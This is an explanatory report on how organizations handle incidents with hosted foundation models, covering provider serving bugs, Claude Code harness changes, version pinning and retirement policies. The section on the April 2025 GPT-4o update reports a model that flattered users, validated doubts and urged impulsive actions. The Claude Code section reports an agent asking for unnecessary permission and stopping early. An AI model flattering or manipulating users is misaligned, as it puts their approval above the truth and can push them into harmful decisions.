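# Incident response for organizations that depend on third-party foundation models

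## What does an organization depend on when it uses another company's model?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad collection of text, images or other data so that it can do many tasks, from answering customers' questions to writing software. Training one takes more money and computing power than most organizations have, so most use a model that belongs to somebody else. Usually the model runs on its owner's machines, and the organization sends it text over the internet and gets text back. In this report, the provider is the company that trains the model, runs it for others, or does both. The customer is the organization that builds on the model, and the users are the people the customer serves.

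Incident response is the organized work of noticing a problem in a computer system, limiting the damage, finding the cause and getting back to normal. Security teams have practiced it for decades, mostly on systems they run themselves. When a model is hosted by another company, that company can change it, break it, lose control of it or switch it off, and the customer may find out only when its own users complain.

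The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang et al., 2026) found that 63% of the financial firms surveyed, and 65% of the regulators, use internal workflows built on external foundation models. OpenAI's models were the most common, used by 76% of firms, followed by Google's at 57% and Anthropic's at 35%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so many firms must depend on more than one provider. More firms use OpenAI's models than report such workflows, so the 63% figure probably leaves out firms that use a model in a looser way, such as through a chat assistant.

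The pattern is similar in Britain, although the figures there cover all the AI that firms get from outside, not only foundation models. They come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms listed, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Among the systems that firms rated most important to their business, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. The sample is small, with about 100 firms completing the full questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey. The firms were also describing their own systems. Still, outside suppliers seem to have a larger share of the systems whose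 failure would do the most harm than of AI systems overall.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to sort letters from policyholders. The insurer's software assembles a request containing the text of the letter, the name of the model, a few settings, and a system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the letter, such as a list of six categories and a direction to answer with one of them. The software sends the request through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program asks another for work. If the software also gives the model tools and a memory of earlier steps, engineers call it a harness.

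The insurer may reach the provider through a gateway, which is software or a rented service that forwards requests to one or more providers. The gateway checks who sent each request, tracks spending, and can send requests to another provider when one is down.

The provider runs the request through a safeguard layer of rules and classifiers. Classifiers are smaller models that score text for signs of, for example, attempted hacking or weapon-making. The layer can let a request through, refuse it, or send it to a different model. A legitimate letter about a chemical fire in a garage might trigger these safeguards. The provider's software then routes the request to a data center, a group of chips and a copy of the model with spare capacity. If one product name covers several models, the software may also choose among them.

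The request now reaches the weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that holds what the model has learned. The serving stack (the hardware and code that turn weights into answers) splits the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the weights in a long calculation that gives a probability for every token that could come next. The sampling step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The calculation and sampling repeat until the answer is complete.

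Temperature controls how often this draw produces a less likely token. At a temperature *T*, each token's probability is proportional to its value at a temperature of 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, then lowering it to 0.5 squares those numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. Close to zero, the most likely token is chosen nearly every time. Even then, two runs can differ, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

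The finished answer may go through the safeguard layer a second time before it returns to the insurer's software. It comes with metadata, typically the name of the model, the number of tokens billed and the reason the answer ended.

| Layer | Who can change it | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application, system prompt, harness | The customer, or the vendor of the harness | Everything it wrote itself |
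| Gateway | The customer if it runs its own, otherwise the gateway company | Full logs on its own gateway; on a rented one, whatever the company shares |
| Safeguard layer | The provider | A refusal, sometimes a notice that another model answered; not the rules or the scores |
| Routing | The provider | Usually nothing beyond the model name in the reply |
| Weights | Whoever hosts the model | A name and perhaps a version date; the numbers themselves only if the developer has published them |
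| Sampling | The provider; the customer sets the temperature where the API allows it | Its own settings, not the code that applies them |

The provider controls most of what the table lists and can change much of it without changing the weights. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, an entry in a risk framework from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists several such changes. The provider may place its own hidden system prompt before the customer's and rewrite it for safety or legal reasons. It may move the model to other hardware or change the quantization, which is the precision with which it stores the weights (lower precision takes less memory and gives slightly different results). It may also change how text is split into tokens, or the default values the API uses when a customer leaves a setting blank. Any of these changes can alter the answers to an identical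 request. Customers can often pin a model by requesting a specific dated version by name, but it is not clear that a version name covers all of these changes.

### Routes of purchase

How many companies can make such changes depends on where the customer bought the model.

An organization that buys access directly from the model's developer has the shortest chain of suppliers. One company trains and serves the model, writes the safeguards and decides when to retire it. The organization has a contract with that company and has only one place to ask if something looks wrong.

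A cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure sells access to models from several developers alongside its other services. This is convenient for a large organization that already has a contract, a billing account and a security review in place with the platform. But the platform may have its own serving stack, safeguards and retirement dates, so a model sold under the same name may behave slightly differently depending on where it is bought. A warning from the developer may also have to pass through the platform before it reaches the customer. In Britain, the choice of seller also affects whether a regulator oversees the supplier. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties to the financial system, and Wraight reported that they are units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. A bank has a direct contract with an overseen supplier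 if it buys a model through one of these companies, but not if it buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

An inference host runs models on its own machines for customers. These are often open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download. The developer of an open-weight model cannot alter a copy that the host already has, but the host can, and it also chooses the quantization, the software and the sampling defaults. The customer can switch to another host and use the same published weights, or run them itself if it has the hardware.

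An organization is probably in the weakest position when its model comes inside another vendor's product, such as a help-desk tool with a built-in assistant. The organization is a customer of the vendor, which is in turn a customer of the model provider. It may not know which model it is using, and it typically doesn't set the temperature or see the system prompt. The vendor can switch providers overnight without changing any version number the organization would recognize. A large firm may well use all four routes in different departments, which makes it hard even to list all its models.

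### Four kinds of upstream incident

Trouble that starts with a supplier, upstream of the customer, takes one of four forms. For the insurer they would look like this:

- Silent change: the model's behavior changes and nobody told the customer beforehand. The new behavior may be better by most standards. If the model starts to explain its choice of category in a friendly sentence, and the insurer's software expects a single word, the sorting stops working anyway.
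- Degradation: the model still answers, but its answers get worse or slower. A fault in the serving stack can do this without anyone having decided to change anything.
- Compromise: somebody gains access to the provider, the host, the gateway or the model without permission. The intruder might read policyholders' letters, or tamper with the answers.
- Withdrawal: the insurer loses access to the model, because the provider retires it, closes the account or obeys a government order. An outage puts the customer in the same position for a few hours.

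These categories overlap. An unannounced update that makes the answers worse is both a silent change and a degradation. Silent changes, degradations and some compromises can also begin with the same symptom, a rise in wrongly sorted letters, and the customer has to start responding before it knows which one it faces.

### How security teams respond, and what they need for it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the current American guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It is voluntary for private organizations. It replaced a 2012 edition that presented incident response as a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. That loop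 suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The new edition divides the work into six functions. Three of them prepare for incidents. Govern covers policy and who has the authority to do what, Identify covers knowing one's systems, suppliers and risks, and Protect covers safeguards, including backups and logs (records of what happens on a computer). The other three, Detect, Respond and Recover, are the response itself. Lessons from any function are used to improve all six as soon as somebody learns them, without waiting for a closing meeting.

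When an intruder breaks into the insurer's own claims server, monitoring software that gathers the logs in one place flags a strange login. Analysts investigate and declare an incident once the evidence meets criteria the insurer set in advance. They cut the server off from the network (containment) and use the logs to work out the order of events and the root cause. They then delete the intruder's software and disable the stolen accounts (eradication), check that a backup is clean, and restore the server from it. Afterwards they watch the restored server for a while and write a report.

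If the fault is inside the hosted model, the insurer has its own record of requests and replies, if it kept one. The logs that would explain the fault (which copy of the model answered, what the classifiers scored, what the engineers had recently installed) are on the provider's machines. The insurer can still contain the incident by stopping its requests or switching to a fallback model that it has tested in advance. It cannot eradicate the fault, because it has no access to the hosted model. Unless the weights are public, only the provider can restore an earlier version.

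Some of the difficulty would remain even with full access. According to a post on AI incidents by Microsoft's security staff, responders traditionally reproduce a failure by repeating the input that caused it, then repeat that input again to confirm the fix. This method is less reliable for a model, which can give a harmful answer today and a harmless one to the same prompt tomorrow. The cause may also be a combination of training data, later adjustments and the user's own text, with no single defect to find. To protect privacy, AI systems tend to keep few logs and delete them early, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Microsoft can at least look inside the AI systems it operates, but its customers face the same problems with less access.

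An organization's incident response may also never start, because some problems with a provider's model may not count as incidents. Nelson and colleagues take their definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. It covers events that endanger the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority", and violations of law or of security policy. This includes compromise, and one of their examples is an attacker who tampers with a vendor's software before it reaches customers. But a provider is normally within its rights when it updates its own model, runs it with a bug, or retires it. On a plain reading, silent change, most degradation and most withdrawals are therefore not incidents, and a security team that follows the definition strictly could leave them to whoever owns the product. A customer can fix this in its own policy, where Nelson and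 colleagues expect each organization to define its terms. They also give high priority to monitoring outside services for "deviations from expected behavior", a description that fits silent change well.

The guidance relies on contracts to make up for the missing access. Under what Nelson and colleagues call a shared responsibility model, the organization hands some of its response work to the supplier, and the contract sets out who does what, who informs whom, and who may act on whose behalf. They also want supply-chain requirements to include incident disclosure. Sharing the work helps because a supplier can compare events across all its customers and may spot an attack before any one of them could. But the customer can investigate only as far as the contract's wording and the supplier's openness allow.

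British financial firms already work largely on this basis. Wraight reported that in the Bank of England survey, 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contractual arrangements. They do not seem comfortable with this. Forty percent rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

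## How can a model get worse while its name stays the same?

The model name in an API request identifies only part of the system that produces the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three episodes in which their models got worse under unchanged names. In April 2025, OpenAI put a newly trained version behind an existing name. Anthropic traced the problems in the summer of 2025 to faults in its serving stack, and those in the spring of 2026 to faults in the harness of its coding tool. These accounts are detailed, but each comes from the company responsible, and outsiders don't have the logs to check them.

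### Three bugs in Claude's serving stack, August and September 2025

Claude is Anthropic's family of models. Opus is large and expensive, Haiku is small and cheap, and Sonnet is in between. In August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated bugs and described them in a postmortem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the postmortem.

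The earliest bug was a routing error. A provider can set up separate groups of servers for different context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Anthropic's routing software apparently sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong group. According to Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the error began on August 5, affected a small percentage of requests at first, grew worse from August 29 and ended on September 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

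Another bug corrupted the output. Anthropic had misconfigured some of the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and this caused an error while the model was generating tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* mentions odd characters and broken code. If an error gives a high probability to a token that doesn't belong, the sampling step may well pick it, and the rest of the answer then continues from the mistake. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.

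The remaining bug was in the choice of tokens. Before drawing a token, the sampling code often discards all but the *k* most likely candidates, a method called top-*k* sampling. Finding exactly those *k* among tens of thousands takes time, so engineers sometimes use a faster, approximate search. The compiler that translates their code into instructions for the TPUs had a hidden bug that made it translate the approximate search incorrectly.

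Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and *k* is 2. A working search keeps the first two and rescales them to about 67% and 33%. A faulty search that misses the best token keeps the other two and rescales them to 75% and 25%, so the best token cannot appear. Lowering the temperature normally makes answers more dependable, but here it only makes the code pick the second-best token more often.

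This bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ. It is probably the bug Anthropic listed in the status log as affecting some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic added that the logged bug had affected Opus 3, an older model.

Anthropic's internal checks missed these faults at first, and its engineers identified them only after many users had complained. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a fault on one kind does not affect requests that go to another. Averages can also hide a fault like this. If misrouted answers score 10 points lower on some test, and 16% of requests are misrouted, as in the worst hour, the average falls by only 1.6 points, which is hard to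 detect without a large test set.

Anthropic promised to make its evaluations (tests that score a model's answers) more sensitive and to run them in more places. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy, which suggests that its engineers had trouble examining the conversations that had gone wrong. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, criticized Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug because it only printed its results for somebody to read, whereas an ordinary unit test (a small automatic check on one piece of code) would have reported the failure by itself.

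None of these accounts involves new weights. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has emphasized that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic could have kept that promise all summer and still served worse answers. The status log lists the Claude API among the affected services, so organizations with products built on Claude were exposed along with people using Anthropic's chat assistant.

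### The harness around Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is an agent that reads, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. Anthropic also writes its harness, the software that determines what the model receives with each request. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new wave of complaints to three changes in that harness. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Anthropic wrote that the API was not affected. A customer whose own software called the API should therefore have noticed no change there, even while its programmers got worse results from the same model in Claude Code.

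On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much a model writes out for itself before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more tokens. With high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box, but users soon complained. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see, but most users still left it on medium.

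Anthropic later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said it reversed the change on April 7. That date seems to be right only for some customers. In Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the April 7 release restores high effort for Team and Enterprise customers, people who pay through an API key, and those who reach Claude through a cloud platform. Pro and Max subscribers are not on that list, and they got the old default back in the week of April 20, according to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026).

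The next change, on March 26, was meant to reduce processing but contained a bug. A provider can store the text it has already processed in a cache and reuse it when the conversation continues. It deletes the cache after a period of inactivity, so the next message makes it process the entire conversation again. To reduce the amount of text to process, Anthropic had Claude Code drop the model's older reasoning when a session resumed after more than an hour idle. Claude Code was supposed to do this once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was dropped. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

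The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. The company described idle sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open at the time, and he estimates that more than half of his prompting went into them. A test plan based on Anthropic's idea of normal use would have missed much of the way he used the product.

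The last change was a single line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After more complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who reported that the length instructions were still there after that date, and that a script countering them improved the results. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is one person's experience, without measurements.

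Customers would have struggled to work this out from the release notes. The changelog entry for April 10 lists dozens of fixes but does not mention the reasoning bug, and the entries for April 16 do not mention the length limit. A dialog box did announce the lower effort setting, but users can easily dismiss a dialog box, and it does not reach automated processes. One developer on Hacker News wrote that they learned of the change only after the quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work.

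InfoQ also described a complaint, which Anthropic's postmortem does not address, that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, the cheaper model, more often than users expect and shows this only in its detailed logs. (Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 also sends some requests to a weaker model, for safety reasons.) A person using the tool may notice a poor answer and correct it, but one commenter warned that in an automated pipeline, nobody may notice until three tasks later.

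### What one team's logs showed

The best-known evidence from outside Anthropic was an analysis posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It covered 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main findings. From late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. It made more mistakes, stopped too early, asked for unnecessary permission and needed much more correction. The analysis linked these changes to shallower reasoning and called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

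Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, objected on GitHub and Hacker News that in February Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, which also kept it out of the logs on users' computers. A program reading those logs would wrongly report that the model had stopped reasoning. This is a serious objection to any measurement of reasoning depth after the change, but it does not affect the counts of files read and edited, which the logs still record. Those counts are probably the strongest part of the analysis, although they describe only one team's work, and Claude Opus 4.6 both analyzed the logs and wrote the report.

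Anthropic's postmortem supports Laurenzo's main point, that Claude Code had got worse, but it matches the details less well. InfoQ wrote that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, which seems too generous. Laurenzo's report was already circulating on April 6, ten days before Anthropic added the length limit, and the decline it describes starts in late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's explanation for the earlier decline was that Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason about each task. Anthropic does not count this as a fault in its postmortem. So the lower default fits the behavior in early March, the reasoning bug could explain what happened after March 26, and a February decline would need some other cause.

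A commenter in the same thread, noxa, who claimed to have written the report, made a stronger accusation. Noxa said that Anthropic varied the depth of reasoning with server load, had kept it at about a tenth of the earlier depth almost around the clock for a month, and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Noxa also said this happened at maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If so, the lower default could not have been responsible, and the reasoning bug was less than two weeks old, so it could not explain the whole month. Either noxa's measurements were wrong or there was a problem that Anthropic did not report.

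There are few other outside measurements. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, told *Forbes* that his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported this figure alongside one from the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so Veracode's results are little evidence of a decline. Kennedy's figure is far larger than the 3% that Anthropic measured for the length limit alone, but the two are hard to compare because they use different tests and Kennedy's may include the effects of all three changes.

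### The flattering GPT-4o, April 2025

The earliest of the three episodes involved a change to the model itself. GPT-4o was then the standard model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had given it five major updates since its launch in May 2024 without renaming it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out another. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth.

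OpenAI updates a model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked helpful, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

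Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update. It also expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and said little about it in the release notes.

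By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The free version of ChatGPT was back to normal by April 29, and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the "last couple" of updates had made the model too flattering, as quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. If he literally meant more than one update, the problem began before April 24.

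It is not clear whether the update reached customers who used GPT-4o through the API. In both its long account and its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote only about ChatGPT and did not say whether any API model was affected. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, pointed out that ChatGPT ran its own custom version of GPT-4o, so the dated versions sold through the API were probably unaffected. An alias that followed ChatGPT's version would have changed along with it.

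### How long customers waited

The numbers in brackets in the table are days from the start of each fault. Where faults overlapped, the complaints cannot be attributed to any one of them.

| Fault | Began | Complaints | Provider acknowledged it | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | Aug 5, 2025 | During August, widespread by the end of the month | Sep 9 (35) | Sep 4 (30) |
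| Corrupted output | Aug 25, 2025 | Overlapping | By Aug 30 for Opus (5 at most) | Aug 28 for Opus 4.1 (3), Sep 2 for Sonnet 4 (8) |
| Faulty token selection | About Aug 26, 2025 | Overlapping | Sep 9 (14) | Sep 5 (10), by Sep 12 for Opus 3 |
| Lower default effort | Mar 4, 2026 | Early March | Announced at launch; called a mistake on Apr 23 (50) | Apr 7 (34), or the week of Apr 20 for Pro and Max (at least 47) |
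| Discarded reasoning | Mar 26, 2026 | Overlapping | Apr 23 (28) | Apr 10 (15) |
| Length limit in the prompt | Apr 16, 2026 | Overlapping | Apr 23 (7) | Apr 20 (4) |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Apr 24, 2025 | Within three days | By Apr 29 (5) | Prompt change on Apr 27 (3), old version back from Apr 28–29 (4–5) |

In most of these cases the provider explained the fault only after repairing it. The notice that Willison quoted about Opus 4.1 dates the fault to the hour, 56.5 hours in all, but Anthropic had already gone back to the older serving software when it published the notice. Such a notice comes too late for a customer to switch to another model, but its exact start and end times help the customer find the work that the faulty model did and check it again.

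OpenAI was much faster, but it had an easier problem. Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT got the same update within two days, the flattery was obvious, and the company could restore the old version in one step. Anthropic's bugs each affected some requests some of the time. It began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. At first, it couldn't reproduce the problems in its evaluations or in its own use of the tool.

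That explains the slow diagnosis better than it explains how Anthropic responded to complaints. Nolan reported that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected accusations that it lacked transparency and pointed to its full account of the causes. Kennedy was glad of the explanation but called the month's wait for it "crummy".

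### Did Anthropic make Claude worse on purpose?

Both times Claude got worse, many users suspected that Anthropic had done it deliberately. The usual theory was that the company was short of computing power and saved some by making the model reason less or by swapping in a model that needed less. In 2026 some also thought Anthropic wanted the capacity for Mythos, a larger model it had not yet released to the public.

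In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In its 2026 postmortem, it said more broadly that it never intentionally degrades its models, and a spokesperson denied that it does so to serve demand.

The shortage of computing power was real. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had repeated outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and it told *Fortune* that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about 80-fold. OpenAI's revenue chief also accused Anthropic of buying too little computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor. The shortage gives Anthropic a motive but doesn't show that the company acted on it.

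Most of the bugs suggest that Anthropic was not secretly trying to save capacity. Putting stray characters into an answer saves no computing power, and neither does choosing the wrong token. The reasoning bug of 2026 probably wasted some. The harness kept removing text from the conversation, so the stored copy no longer matched and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. One Hacker News commenter suspected that the original idea of trimming idle sessions was meant to cut costs and that speed was an excuse. Anthropic's own account mentions both speed and cost, though the cost it describes is the user's.

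The lower default effort is harder to defend. Anthropic made that change on purpose, after its tests had shown that the answers would be slightly worse. Cherny said it was partly a response to complaints that Claude used too many tokens, but using fewer tokens also reduces the load on Anthropic's servers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that the change was related to limited computing power. The statement that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models can still be true if "models" means the weights and the serving stack but not the products around them, a distinction that customers whose coding tool got worse may understandably miss.

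Noxa's theory of secret limits that vary with load has less evidence behind it. Users' reports in the Hacker News thread conflict. One user got a poor result with maximum effort at three in the morning UTC, "as far away from peak hours as it gets", which doesn't fit a load-based limit. Two others had seen the same decline in Claude models through software other than Claude Code, which would contradict Anthropic's claim that the harness was to blame, but neither gave measurements. Another commenter asked noxa to test the theory by running the same prompts through a subscription and through the API and comparing the reasoning. Another user replied about noxa's settings but gave no results.

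Some of the complaints may also have come from habituation, in which people get used to a good tool and start to notice its faults, rather than from any change in Claude. Willison wrote in 2025 that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. In both episodes, though, many users who complained were right that something had changed, even if they were wrong about the cause.

Secret throttling is possible but poorly supported by this evidence. There is much better evidence that Anthropic openly accepted somewhat worse answers in exchange for speed and fewer tokens when it was short of computing power. Of the two explanations a customer can confirm, bugs and tradeoffs, tradeoffs may be more worrying, because a provider has every reason to fix a bug but may make the same tradeoff again the next time it runs short of capacity.

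## What does pinning a model version guarantee?

Pinning means requesting a snapshot, a specific version of a model that the provider says it will not alter. The alternative is an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version. Pinning would probably have protected a customer from the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but not from Anthropic's serving bugs that summer, which did not change the model's weights.

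### Snapshots and aliases

A date in the name used to be a good sign of a snapshot. In OpenAI's API, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 is a snapshot, while chat-latest is an alias that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved that alias on November 24, 2026, and plans to keep moving it regularly. Newer names make it harder to tell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only name it lists is gpt-6-astra, without a date. When OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, o3, its research manager Ted Sanders wrote that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new name. He also wrote that the company never silently changes models in the API, with chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception. If that still holds, gpt-6-astra works as a snapshot, but a customer could not rely on an employee's remark the way it relies on a contract.

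Anthropic dropped the dates from its model IDs in 2026, so an undated ID can now be either an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Google's names can be ambiguous too. In May 2026, Google Cloud listed gemini-2.5-pro both as a stable model and as an "auto-updated alias" that pointed to it.

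On Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer's software sends requests to a deployment, which is a named installation of a model that the customer sets up. Microsoft offers three upgrade settings. The first moves the deployment whenever a new version becomes the default, which Microsoft announces at least two weeks ahead. The second moves it only when its current version retires. The third leaves it on its current version, and it stops working when that version retires. With the first setting, the deployment behaves like an alias, even if the customer originally chose a dated version.

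### What happens at retirement

A pinned model version works only until the provider retires it. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, naming a retirement date and recommending a replacement. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retirement, and it tends to give little more. On November 23, 2026, it announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, 60 days later.

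OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. Three months is its minimum for specialized variants, such as models tuned for chat or coding, and these don't look like specialized variants. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its list of retirements.

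The same snapshot can also have different lifetimes at different sellers. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, but OpenAI's own API is due to serve it until January 14, 2027. Microsoft moved the affected Standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which had not been available as a Standard deployment before, so customers who wanted to try it before the move had to set up a different type of deployment.

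Google went further on October 8, 2026, when it began to route requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. It had released 3.7 Flash for general use only 56 days earlier, at an introductory price that was supposed to last through December. Google may have warned customers elsewhere, but its changelog has no earlier entry about either change. A redirect avoids an outage, but a customer may prefer the outage. Somebody will notice within minutes if the insurer's letter-sorting requests start to fail, but perhaps nobody will notice if another model starts to answer them.

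Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), does not migrate customers automatically. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model.

| Seller | What it promises to keep fixed | Minimum notice | A pinned request after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A specific version of the model, for consistent behavior | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Fails |
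| Anthropic | Weights and configuration, but not serving infrastructure | 60 days | Fails |
| Google Cloud and Google's Gemini API | Not spelled out in the definition of a stable model | No general minimum | Fails on Google Cloud; the Gemini API has redirected some |
| Microsoft | Weights and APIs | 60 days; 30 for previews | Fails or goes to a newer model, depending on deployment type and setting |
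| AWS | Not covered by its lifecycle policy | 6 months or 45 days | Fails |

### Which layers a pin freezes

Pinning a model version normally freezes its weights. Anthropic also promises not to update the "configuration" of an existing model, but it lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as infrastructure that can change. It expects the effects to be minor, and tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. So a customer that sees a pinned model's behavior change has no grounds, on this policy alone, to claim that Anthropic broke its promise.

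Microsoft seems to promise more, stating that once a model is generally available, patches for security vulnerabilities "don't affect outputs". That covers only one kind of update to the serving stack and leaves out classifiers, routing and faults. Claude models on Azure are a further complication because Anthropic operates that service itself and sets its retirement dates.

A customer can state every setting in its requests instead of relying on defaults, and can often pin the API version separately from the model. But the provider can still remove a setting. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the API version of October 21, 2026, and requests to that version now return an error if they include them. On newer models, even earlier API versions reject any value except the default. If the insurer had used a low temperature to keep its sorting consistent, it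 would have to remove the setting and rely on the prompt.

Pinning a model version does not pin the harness. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 without changing the model's name. A customer that uses someone else's harness has to pin that software too, if the vendor allows it.

Nor does a pin remove the variation between runs, which FINOS treats as a remaining risk.

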